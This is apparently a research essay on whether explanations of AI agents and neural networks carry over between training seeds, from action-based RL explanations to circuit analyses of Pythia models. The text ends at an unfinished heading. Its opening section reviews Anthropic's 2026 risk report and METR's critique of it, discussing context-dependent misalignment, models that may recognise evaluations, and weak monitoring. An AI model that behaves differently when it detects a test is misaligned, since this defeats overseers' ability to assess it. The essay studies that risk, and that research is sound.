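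Anthropic's formal case for the safety of its models uses evidence about training as well as behaviour. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to be present without its knowledge. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial, the particular training that these models received, and an assessment of the models themselves. Only the last depends directly on what the models do in tests. The other three concern how likely training was to produce a severely misaligned model, which passing a test does not change.

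Anthropic makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, arguing that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. The overall rating for this kind of risk rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

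METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

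The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions did not change before publication. They avoid the question of motives almost entirely. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its goals, but this becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

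## Does watching an agent's actions explain its policy?

People can want an explanation of an agent's behaviour without caring about its ultimate goal. A doctor who receives a treatment recommendation may only need to know which facts about the patient led to it and why the system ranked it above the alternative. If the weights are unavailable or unreadable, the only way to find out is to run the agent and study what it does.

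A complete record of an agent's actions is accurate but far too long to explain its policy. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, recorded about 98,000 steps for one agent on a simple balancing task. Such a log also contains no information about states the agent never visited. Researchers therefore select a few episodes, fit a simpler model to the actions, or change the state and see whether the action changes.

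### Selecting episodes

A method called HIGHLIGHTS makes a short film of the agent. *From Actions to Words* (2025) sets out the steps. The agent plays in simulation, and each state s gets an importance score based on Q(s, a), the return that the agent expects after taking action a there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The score is high where a wrong move would be expensive. If a new state scores higher than the least important state in the film, it takes that state's place, along with the steps just before and after it. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, use a version that subtracts the second-best value instead of the worst. Here are both scores for the right-first policy on the nine-cell grid:

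| Cell | Best value | Second-best | Worst | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.073 | 0 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.154 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.171 | 0.09 |
| F | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.1 |

Both scores give more weight to C and F, where only one move is best. The second score is zero in A and B, the only cells on the route where the agent could have moved differently without losing reward. In a longer task, a film made this way would mostly show moves that every good agent makes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly notes that importance scores tend to pick out extreme behaviour, in states where the agent risks doing very badly.

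Amitai and Amir point out that two good agents can produce similar films even if they act differently in many states the films don't show. They therefore run one agent and check at every step what the other would do. Where the two disagree, each continues alone for a few steps, and the program compares the values of the states they reach. The film shows the disagreements with the largest differences in value. In a user study, people identified the stronger of two agents more reliably from these films than from separate HIGHLIGHTS films.

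This ranking also gives no weight to disagreements that lead to equally valuable states. If right-first and down-first choose different moves in A, two moves later they are in C and G. Both cells are worth 0.9, so the disagreement scores zero. Amitai and Amir want such disagreements to score low, because a choice like overtaking on the left or the right may have no lasting effect. That works for finding the better agent, but showing how two equally good agents differ would require another ranking, perhaps by how long their routes stay apart.

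### Fitting a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, fit one to a trained network. They run the network, record its action in each state, and fit a tree to the results. Then they repeatedly run the latest tree, add the network's choices in the states it reaches to the data, and fit a new tree. States where a mistake could lose more reward count for more. Their trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned perfect scores on three simple control tasks, including a version of the video game Pong.

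A perfect score does not make the tree an accurate description of the network. Bastani and colleagues' guarantee concerns the return that the tree's action gives up compared with the network's:

$$\ell(s) = V(s) - Q(s, \text{tree}(s))$$

Here V(s) is the value of following the network from state s. If the network goes right in A and the tree goes down, the loss is 0.729 − 0.729 = 0. By this measure, "go down until the wall, then right" is a perfect substitute for a network that goes right first, although it gives the wrong first move. In practice the tree is fitted to the network's own actions, which pushes it towards the same route, but the guarantee doesn't require the routes to match.

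Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which one simple policy matches the expert's action in nearly every state it visits but earns no reward, while another often chooses differently from the expert and earns almost the full reward.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) describes how to train a decision tree that can be formally checked and then used in place of a neural network. For that purpose, it is enough that the tree earns the same return as the network. To explain the network, the tree must also act as the network does, a property called fidelity. *MoËT* (2019), which builds on this method, treats reward and fidelity as separate measures.

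### Changing the state until the action changes

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids the fidelity problem by querying the policy itself. It explains one action in one state. The user describes the state as a list of factors, such as a taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the total difference in their numerical factors plus the number of other factors that differ.

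The search starts from the state in question and spreads outwards one unit of change at a time. If the policy takes the same action in a neighbouring state, that state joins the "robustness region" and the search continues from there. If the action differs, the search records that state as a counterfactual and stops in that direction. The nearest counterfactuals show the smallest changes that would have altered the decision.

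In one test, the trained agent chose to pick up a passenger next to its taxi. The robustness region held only three states, which differed in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action. In another state, the trained agent drove south, and the region held 125 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drove north there, and any single change to the state altered its action. A small region can therefore come from a precise policy or a poorly learned one, and the user has to know the task to tell which.

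On the nine-cell grid, this method can separate agents that look the same on their usual route. Right-first and switched both go right from A, through B and C. The region around A has six cells for right-first and five for switched. The nearest cell with a different action is C for right-first, while C and E tie for nearest for switched. The method finds the difference because it tests states that the agent would never reach on its own.

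Elashkin and Grumberg's method gives exact answers about the policy it queries, but the full search becomes slow when the region is large. The user's choice of factors also determines which changes count as small, and if the factors are raw pixels, the counterfactuals may mean little to a person.

### Why right and not down?

The search shows when right-first would stop going right, but not why it goes right in A when down is just as good. Answering that requires a contrastive explanation, which explains an event by comparing it with an alternative. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) takes its standard from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we have to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

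"Because it earns reward" meets this standard for some questions. It explains why the agent goes right instead of into the wall, since hitting the wall would reduce its return by 0.073. But it cannot explain why the agent goes right instead of down, because both choices earn 0.729 and the same explanation would fit an agent that went down.

Software that explains plans has this problem too. According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), the basic way to answer "why not the other plan?" is to construct that plan and show that it misses the goal or is less optimal. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) proposes listing the actions added and removed, and the difference in cost. For the right-first and down-first routes on the grid, that list would be correct and the difference in cost would be zero.

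The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called such cases "picking" rather than "choosing". She and Sidney Morgenbesser defined choosing as taking something when differences in preference determine what is taken (quoted in Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*). Ullmann-Margalit stressed that important decisions can also involve picking, because the reasons for each option can balance there too.

An agent's choice between equally rewarded actions can still have a causal explanation. If chance in training left the agent with a slightly higher estimate for "right" than for "down", that error explains why it goes right. This explanation does meet Lipton's standard, because an agent with the opposite error would have gone down. The reward explains why the agent takes one of the six shortest routes, and the training history explains why it takes that particular one.

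Explanations need the same care when rewards are nearly equal. Suppose going down earned 0.0001 less than going right. "It goes right because that earns more" would still be the wrong explanation if training was too imprecise to detect the difference and the agent would have gone right even if the rewards were equal.

The argument applies only where the reward doesn't determine the action. In C and F it does, so "because it earns reward" is a good explanation. How often that explanation fails in a realistic task depends on how many decisions are close to tied, and nobody can determine that from a recording of the agent or a decision tree fitted to its actions.

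### Similar rules, different actions

Liu's study shows that extracted rules can mislead people who use them to compare agents. Liu trained eight agents with different seeds on each of two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the maximum score is 500. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a jointed arm.

To get comparable rules, Liu divided each of the four CartPole measurements into four bins, which gives 256 possible conditions. A rule pairs a condition with an action, such as "in this combination of bins, push left". An agent's rule set included a rule if the agent took that action at least eight times in that condition and on at least 70% of its visits to that condition. The overlap between two rule sets is the number of rules they share divided by the number that appear in either.

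Across the 28 pairs of CartPole agents, the mean overlap was 0.56. Liu then tested one pair, with an overlap of 0.58, on 10,000 new states, half from each agent's own play. The two agents had 77 conditions in common, with the same action for each, but they chose the same action in only 51.4% of the new states. With only two actions, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance.

The agents' behaviour differs far more systematically than the figure of 51.4% suggests, however. In the states from the second agent's play, the second agent split its pushes almost evenly between the two directions, while the first pushed in one direction in 4,994 of 5,000 states. In the states from the first agent's play, the first split its pushes evenly, while the second pushed in the other direction every time. Perhaps each agent balances the pole in its own part of the state space and pushes back towards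 that part when placed elsewhere.

A single counterexample is enough to show that overlapping rules don't guarantee similar behaviour. The study is much weaker evidence about equally rewarded agents, because the two agents Liu compared scored 500 and 131. Four of the eight CartPole agents reached the maximum score, so comparing those four with each other would be a better test.

The bins may also be too coarse. Two agents can have the same most common action in a bin and still act differently in many of its states, and Liu leaves open whether this explains the result. The rules also came from logs of all of training, including exploratory actions, whereas Liu used the fresh states to test the finished agents. Liu worked alone and used two simple tasks, so the figures may not hold in other settings.

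On Acrobot, the mean overlap was 0.096, and the pair Liu examined had different actions for 77 of their 98 shared conditions. But all eight agents earned −500, the worst possible score, when they always took their preferred action. Agents can fail at a task in many ways, so we can infer little from these results about how much successful agents differ.

### Agents that divide the work

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that learned together in the same environment. The method starts with a defined vocabulary of features, such as the direction and distance of each landmark. A program then searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits the recorded actions. One rule for a defender in a pursuit game amounts to "move down if the adversary is close by to the south".

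To compare two rule sets, they apply both to the same state and look at the conclusions, E₁ and E₂, that follow from each:

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

This "semantic distance" is 0 if the conclusions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Veronese and colleagues average it over many states.

In the pursuit game, two defenders try to stay close to a goal landmark and keep away an adversary that doesn't know which of two landmarks is the goal. The defenders' rules differed from each other nearly as much as from the adversary's, although both defenders had trained for the same task. Veronese and colleagues think the defenders most likely developed complementary strategies, such as each covering a different landmark.

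That would make sense, because the defenders' reward depends on how close the nearer one is to the goal, so the other is free to mislead the adversary. But the division of labour was inferred from the distance between the rules, and tracking which landmark each defender covers would test it more directly. If the inference is right, the reward explains why the defenders split up but not why each one took the landmark it did.

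The defenders trained together, so their differences don't show what would happen if someone trained the team again. A second run might produce the same division of labour with the roles swapped. Comparing each defender with its namesake from the first run would then show a large change, even though the team as a whole played the same way.

In a warehouse task where two agents deliver shelves, the agents' rules led to increasingly similar actions as training went on, although the wording of the rules stayed different. Even at the end of training, however, the rules accounted for only about 30% of the agents' actions, so comparing such rules gives a rough guide to the agents themselves. The fit was considerably better in the pursuit game.

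### Identical behaviour, different explanations

The previous two studies compare agents whose actions differ. Gross and colleagues instead wanted policies that act identically and differ only internally. Their agent drives a taxi that must complete five jobs before its fuel runs out. They trained 100 networks with different seeds to copy the actions of an optimal policy, so the networks learned from examples rather than from reward.

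Trial runs can't prove that two of these networks behave identically, because passengers appear at random and any sample of trips might miss a difference. Gross and colleagues used a model checker, a program that works through every possible course of events. The program begins at the starting state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, with its probability, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. The result is a Markov chain, which contains every state the policy can reach and the probability of each step. If two policies have the same chain, no number of trials on that task can distinguish them.

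Of the 100 policies, 82 had identical chains and completed all five jobs with certainty. Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten inputs by how strongly a small change in each would affect each network's output, and the rankings differed. For some policies, fuel came second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while for others the order was reversed. Gross and colleagues list only the 21 policies that share their ranking with at least one other, so most of the 82 seem to have had a unique ranking.

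The rankings disagreed less than this suggests. All 21 listed rankings have the same four inputs in the top four places and the same input in fifth. The top input is always "done". If it marks the end of an episode, as its name suggests, it never changes while the taxi still has decisions to make. A network can be very sensitive to such an input without using it on the task, so these rankings may be a poor guide to what the policies rely on.

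Gross and colleagues also tested five of the matching policies on more than five jobs. The table gives the probability of completing them all.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 100% | 87.5% | 42% | 5% | 0% |
| Best of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best use of any action that one of the five would take | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

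A vote is better than picking one of the five at random, which is the only option for someone who has seen only the original task. But it doesn't beat the best single policy, and it fails completely at eight jobs. The last row shows that the five policies' combined actions contain a perfect solution, but a planner with a full model of the environment would still have to find it. The practical gain is a much smaller search, which involved 6,209 states instead of 72,064.

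The experiment does not show that the differences in the rankings caused the later differences in behaviour, a question Gross and colleagues leave to future work. Two networks could fail at the same point or at different points, whether or not they rank the inputs identically.

### One policy or every policy?

Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations are underdetermined because the same behaviour can have different, equally valid explanations, and they ask which to trust. One reply is that an explanation only has to be true of the policy it describes. If one network is more sensitive to fuel and another to position, we should expect their rankings to differ, and both can be correct. Someone investigating a crash needs to know about the system that was driving, not one that another training run might have produced.

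The reply is right, but it helps less when the explanation is based only on actions. All 82 taxi policies act identically on the original task, so the same recording or decision tree would fit all of them. A tree that checks the fuel first could reproduce the actions of a network that depends mainly on position, which would make it accurate about what the network does but wrong about how it decides. Avoiding this error requires testing the network in new states or examining its internals.

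An explanation also usually implies a prediction. "It turns back when fuel is low" seems to apply to longer journeys as well as the ones observed. Of the five taxi policies that matched on five jobs, one always completed seven jobs and two never did. No rule fitted to their shared behaviour could be right about all of them on the longer task, so an explanation that is true of one policy on one task may not predict what that policy does on a longer one.

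The reply also doesn't apply to people who study one agent to learn something more general. *Can we Agree?* (2023) explains that when equally good ordinary prediction models rely on different features, it is hard to identify which features matter for the task or to draw reliable knowledge from any one explanation. A biologist who trains a model to find which genes matter for a disease has this problem, but a clinic that only wants to check the model it uses may not.

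On the grid, every optimal policy goes down in C, so we can establish this fact about the task by analysing it, without training anything. Going right in A is a fact about one policy, which we can confirm by running that policy. How often a training method produces agents that go right in A is a fact about the method, and we need many training runs to estimate it. Even if ten training runs all produced agents that go right, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that go down would be 26%, because a method with that rate would still produce ten out of ten about one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 runs without an exception.

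## Do findings about one network's internals hold for another trained the same way?

Someone who can inspect a network's weights doesn't have to infer how it decides from its actions alone. On the nine-cell grid, one program stored the right-first policy as a list of moves and another stored it as "go right until the wall, then down". No recording of their moves on that grid could distinguish them, but anyone who read the two programs would know which one could handle a larger grid. Mechanistic interpretability tries to read neural networks in the same way, by working out what their weights compute.

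The theorem on the limits of alignment tests covers only what a system does, so examining a system's internals might reveal that it is misaligned even if it passes every test. The 82 taxi policies that acted identically differed in how sensitive they were to each input.

Two separate problems make it hard to apply findings about one network to another trained the same way. Several explanations may fit a single network equally well. The two networks may also work differently, so that a correct explanation of one is wrong about the other.

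### What counts as an explanation

A circuit is a set of neurons and connections within a neural network that leads from input to output and reproduces some behaviour of the whole network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as a circuit plus a mapping, which assigns meanings to the neurons' activations (the numbers they produce). For example, a mapping might take one neuron's activation to represent whether at least one input is 1.

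Some researchers first find the circuit by removing the parts of the network that the behaviour doesn't need, then interpret what is left. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search for neurons that might implement it. To test a candidate, they run the network on two inputs, take the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate result in one run, and copy them into the other. If the candidate is right, the output should change as the algorithm predicts.

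### One small network, 45,000 explanations

Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation meets these standards, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in more than one way, for example as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse".

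The researchers cut out every possible circuit and ran each as a network of its own. Eighty-five of the circuits computed XOR without error. The researchers then searched each circuit layer by layer for logic gates that matched the activations. Several gates can match the same neuron. For example, if a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if every value above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 count. The researchers kept an interpretation if the neurons in the next layer could also be interpreted consistently.

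The 85 circuits had about 536 surviving interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Méloux and colleagues found a similar result when they started from algorithms. They tried two ways of building XOR and found 159 mappings that passed the copying test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

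The counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count as different if one includes a connection that the other lacks, even if that connection never affects the answer. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added to them, so there is little evidence for ruling out explanations. But it's harder to dismiss two different algorithms that both pass the copying test perfectly in the same network.

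The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its earlier layers were too large to search, but the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a unique explanation is necessary. Classical mechanics has two formulations that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept any explanation that works. The ambiguity matters more when comparing agents. If a researcher finds different algorithms in two agents, both algorithms might fit both agents.

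### Different circuits that do the same job

In larger models, a difference between circuits can be misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five openly released language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. For example, if each letter stands for a token, the model should predict D after "A B C D … A B C".

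The task stayed the same, but the tokens came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. An automated method found the circuits by repeatedly removing the connections that affected the output least. It ran three times for each of the five conditions in each of the five models, producing 75 circuits.

Circuits from different token-frequency bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also improved performance in the others, so these differences don't establish that the models process rare and common tokens differently. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable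 circuits.

Their tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small models on a task in which a cue indicated whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from memory. In six of these models, switching off components directly had already shown that the two rules used different parts of the network, and the tests found that difference too. With the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. The tests also didn't cover differences inside a single component.

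This result is compatible with the XOR experiment. One network can contain many circuits for a task, and a list of their connections doesn't show how many different computations they perform. A researcher who finds different circuits in two agents should therefore first repeat the search on one of them, to learn how much the circuits vary within a single network.

The evaluation method also matters. Researchers often test a circuit with all of its components' outgoing connections in place, including those the search had removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

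### What moved and what stayed the same across seeds

Testing one circuit under several conditions is fairly easy within a single network, but comparing two networks is harder because a component of one has no obvious counterpart in the other. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it would mean for two networks to have the same circuit. The two circuits might do the same job, develop at the same stage of training, sit in similar places, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. Trott considers only the shared job strictly necessary.

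As a test case, Trott chose a very simple component. Language models contain attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens and give each token a weight. A "1-back" head gives most of its weight to the token immediately before the current one. Trott scored each head on a sentence of n tokens by averaging the weight that it gave to the preceding token:

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_2 + w_3 + \dots + w_n}{n-1}$$

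Here w₂ is the weight the head gives to the first token while the model processes the second, and so on. A head's weights add up to 1 at each step, so a head that always used only the previous token would score 1.

Trott applied this score to nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, at 16 points in training. The timing was regular, with the highest-scoring head usually emerging after about 1,000 training steps, when the model had processed roughly 2 billion of its 300 billion tokens. The score curves over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

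The heads' location was less regular. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. A head's position within its layer is arbitrary, like the order of neurons in a layer.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, since any two curves that rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what they contribute to the model's predictions. And 1-back heads are close to the easiest case, because knowing the previous word helps with almost any prediction. Trott chose them for this reason. If nothing about them carried over between seeds, more complicated mechanisms probably wouldn't carry over either.

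Whether a finding carries over therefore depends on how specific it is. The claim that the second head in layer 4 tracks the previous token may be false for a network trained from a different seed. The more general claim that some head tracks the previous token, and that it develops after about 2 billion training tokens, describes all four model sizes fairly well.

### Agents that collect their own data

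Researchers can also compare whole representations, the patterns of activations with which networks encode their inputs. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) describes a method that measures how similar each network's activations are for every pair of states, then compares the two tables of similarities. This avoids matching neurons one by one, which fails if the networks store the same information in a different order. On the grid, researchers could check whether both networks encode cells B and D in nearly the same way.

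Networks can keep different representations even after long identical training. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits in the same order.

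In 16 pairs, the two networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other and at least 97%, but their representations still differed. In a longer experiment with five pairs, 50,000 shared updates didn't remove the difference. The networks also behaved differently on individual images. After 10,000 shared updates, the two networks in a pair misread about 1.4% and 1.5% of the images on average and disagreed on 2.7%, so they can have misread very few of the same images.

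Two networks can represent the same inputs differently even if neither has information the other lacks. Mutlu trained simple classifiers on each network's activations, and with 500 examples per digit, the classifiers did almost equally well for every network.

In reinforcement learning, a difference between two agents' internals can reinforce itself, because an agent's policy determines which data it learns from. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task in which an agent chooses between two branches, S and E, then receives two of three numbers and must reproduce them from an internal code. The code has only two dimensions, so two of the three numbers may have to share a direction, which does no harm unless the agent receives both together.

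Numbers 1 and 2 never arrive together in S, and numbers 2 and 3 never arrive together in E. An agent that nearly always chooses S can therefore store numbers 1 and 2 in the same direction. When it tries E, it confuses 1 with 2 and earns little, so it returns to S. It might have earned more if it had kept choosing E long enough to change how it stores the numbers.

Shi and colleagues trained 100 neural agents that began with a low preference for E and 100 that began with a high one. Only four of the agents that started low ended up favouring E, compared with all of those that started high, and the two groups developed different patterns of confusion between numbers. When the code had 64 dimensions instead of two, every agent ended up favouring E.

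The agents that favoured E earned more reward, but the theorem behind the experiment also covers the case where both branches give the same reward. Suppose that, in this case, the agent always has the best code for its current policy. By symmetry, an agent that starts with more than a 50% chance of choosing E ends up always choosing it, and one that starts below 50% ends up always choosing S. The two agents earn the same reward but act differently and encode the same three numbers differently.

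Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, work out how often two such runs would match. Let q be the probability that a run starts on the S side of the tipping point. Two independent runs end with the same overlaps between the three directions with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If each agent learns one of two policies, the first with probability q, then two independently trained agents have a 50% chance of learning the same policy when q is 0.5 and an 82% chance when q is 0.9. How similar the two agents are on the inside depends on whether they learned the same policy. The calculation applies to one very small task, and nobody knows how strong the effect is in larger agents. But it gives researchers a reason to check that two agents act alike before applying a finding about one to the other.

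### Predicting unfamiliar behaviour from the inside

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, the most direct test of whether networks' internals reveal differences that their scores don't show, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small language-model-style networks to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fit two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither.

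All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues tested them on 1,000 strings like `)(`, which satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule. Sixty-six networks followed the counting rule on every string, while 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of them. Eighteen others relied mostly on whether the first bracket was an opening one, a shortcut that none of them used on familiar strings. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the data could shift the result by more than 90 percentage points.

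Next, Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule using only familiar strings. In some networks, an attention head gave consistently more or consistently less weight to positions where the string up to that point had more closing brackets than opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. But about a third of the networks that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

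The networks also differed in number of layers, number of heads and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. These settings might have predicted the rule without looking inside the networks. The table shows the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting network. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with an unfamiliar setting |
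|---|---|---|
| Bracket-tracking heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings were the best guide when the method had data from other networks with the same settings, but almost useless when it didn't. The internal signs were somewhat useful in both cases.

Networks that differ only in their seed cannot be told apart by their settings. Another experiment came close to isolating this case, using 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. On the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The results differ for a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where only the main-clause rule produces a proper question. All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences.

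Li and colleagues looked for an early attention head that concentrated on the main clause's auxiliary. They found one in 59 models, and about 76% of those mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule, 85% had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models (67%) mostly followed the rule. Finding the head therefore raised the probability that a model did so from 67% to 76%, and not finding it lowered the probability to about 40%. The head provides information that the models' scores did not, but not enough to certify that any single model follows the rule.

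The heads often predicted the behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues tested for causes by replacing the bracket networks' attention patterns with uniform attention. Networks with one kind of tracking head then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. Networks with the more common kind followed it more often, so those heads had been reducing the behaviour they predicted. In the question models, removing the relevant heads changed almost nothing.

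Uniform attention reduced the bracket networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who ran the deletion test only on familiar strings might have concluded that the attention patterns were unimportant, even though they had large effects on unfamiliar strings.

Li and colleagues accept such signs because they aim to predict behaviour, just as geneticists link red hair to painkiller tolerance without claiming that one causes the other. For safety, though, it is risky to rely on a sign that doesn't cause the behaviour, because a change in training might remove the sign and leave the behaviour. Li and colleagues' method also required hundreds of networks and a test that separated the two rules, and developers have no such test for a dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of. Larger models may be harder to study this way, Li and colleagues add, because individual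 heads matter less in them.

When explanations fit familiar data equally well, their predictions on unfamiliar data can help researchers choose between them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that might be using gender directly or using professions as a stand-in for it. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, so the only way to choose between them is to test unfamiliar data on which their predictions differ. This won't help with explanations that make the same predictions everywhere, but it may eliminate many that agree only on a small set of inputs.

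### The cost of studying more than one model

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely check their claims across seeds, stages of training and model sizes. Most circuit studies cover one model, often at a single point in training. Biderman and colleagues think such work describes a finished model without explaining why training produced it, so nobody knows which findings are accidents of one run.

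Several findings about networks' internals have looked better than they were. Some image networks contain neurons that respond to only one class of image. Researchers hoped these would make the networks easy to interpret, but the neurons turned out to be left over from early training and made the networks perform worse. Some popular interpretability methods give plausible interpretations even of untrained networks. Chance can also affect the tools' results. For example, sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that split activations into simpler features, can find different features when only their own initial weights change.

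Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by finding what came next the previous time, are a more encouraging case. Researchers have watched them form during training and found them in many models, so the evidence linking them to the ability to learn from a prompt comes from many networks. Later work found that models rely on these heads less as they memorise a task, which complicates the link.

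Some people working on safety object that reducing harm now is more urgent than developing a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but they blame many recurring failures, such as prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, on the habit of patching finished models.

Checking several stages of training takes relatively little extra computing, because developers can save copies of a model during a run they were going to do anyway, but each additional seed needs a run of its own. Li and colleagues needed only about 25 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train all their bracket networks, but training a large language model from several seeds would take far more computing.

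The number of runs needed depends on what the researcher wants to show. Several Pythia sizes have ten runs each, which make five separate pairs, and *From Plato to Aristotle* calculates that five pairs can be enough to show that two runs don't reliably agree. Showing that runs do reliably agree takes at least 29 pairs, all in agreement, or 58 runs. With fewer, a true agreement rate below 90% couldn't be ruled out at the 5% level, since 0.9²⁸ is just over 5%. If one run cost $100 million, 58 would cost $5.8 billion.

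Smaller models are an obvious substitute, and developers already use them to predict how well a larger model will fit its training data. Trott's results suggest that they could also predict roughly when a simple component will develop. But small bracket networks would have been a poor guide to slightly larger ones. Those with one layer never learned the nesting rule, those with two tended towards it, and those with three varied enormously.

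Researchers could also repeat the interpretation on each new model instead of assuming that old findings still hold. Trott expects better automation to make this easier, but thinks researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble each other to make sense of the results. For a company about to replace one model with another, repeating the analysis should cost far less than training dozens of models for comparison. The company would still have to run the search several times on each model, or it could mistake two interchangeable circuits for a change in how the model works.

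## How well can a retrained model's behaviour be predicted from the old one?

A company that copies a model's weights gets the same policy, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. If it retrains the model, the policy may differ, and the result depends on what the company repeats. It may keep the pretrained network and repeat only the post-training, which costs comparatively little, or it may start from scratch with a new seed and perhaps new data. Even if it keeps the same seed, data and code, it may train on different hardware.

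The answer also depends on what someone wants to predict. It is easier to predict what share of harmful requests a new model will refuse than whether it will refuse a particular one.

### Path dependence

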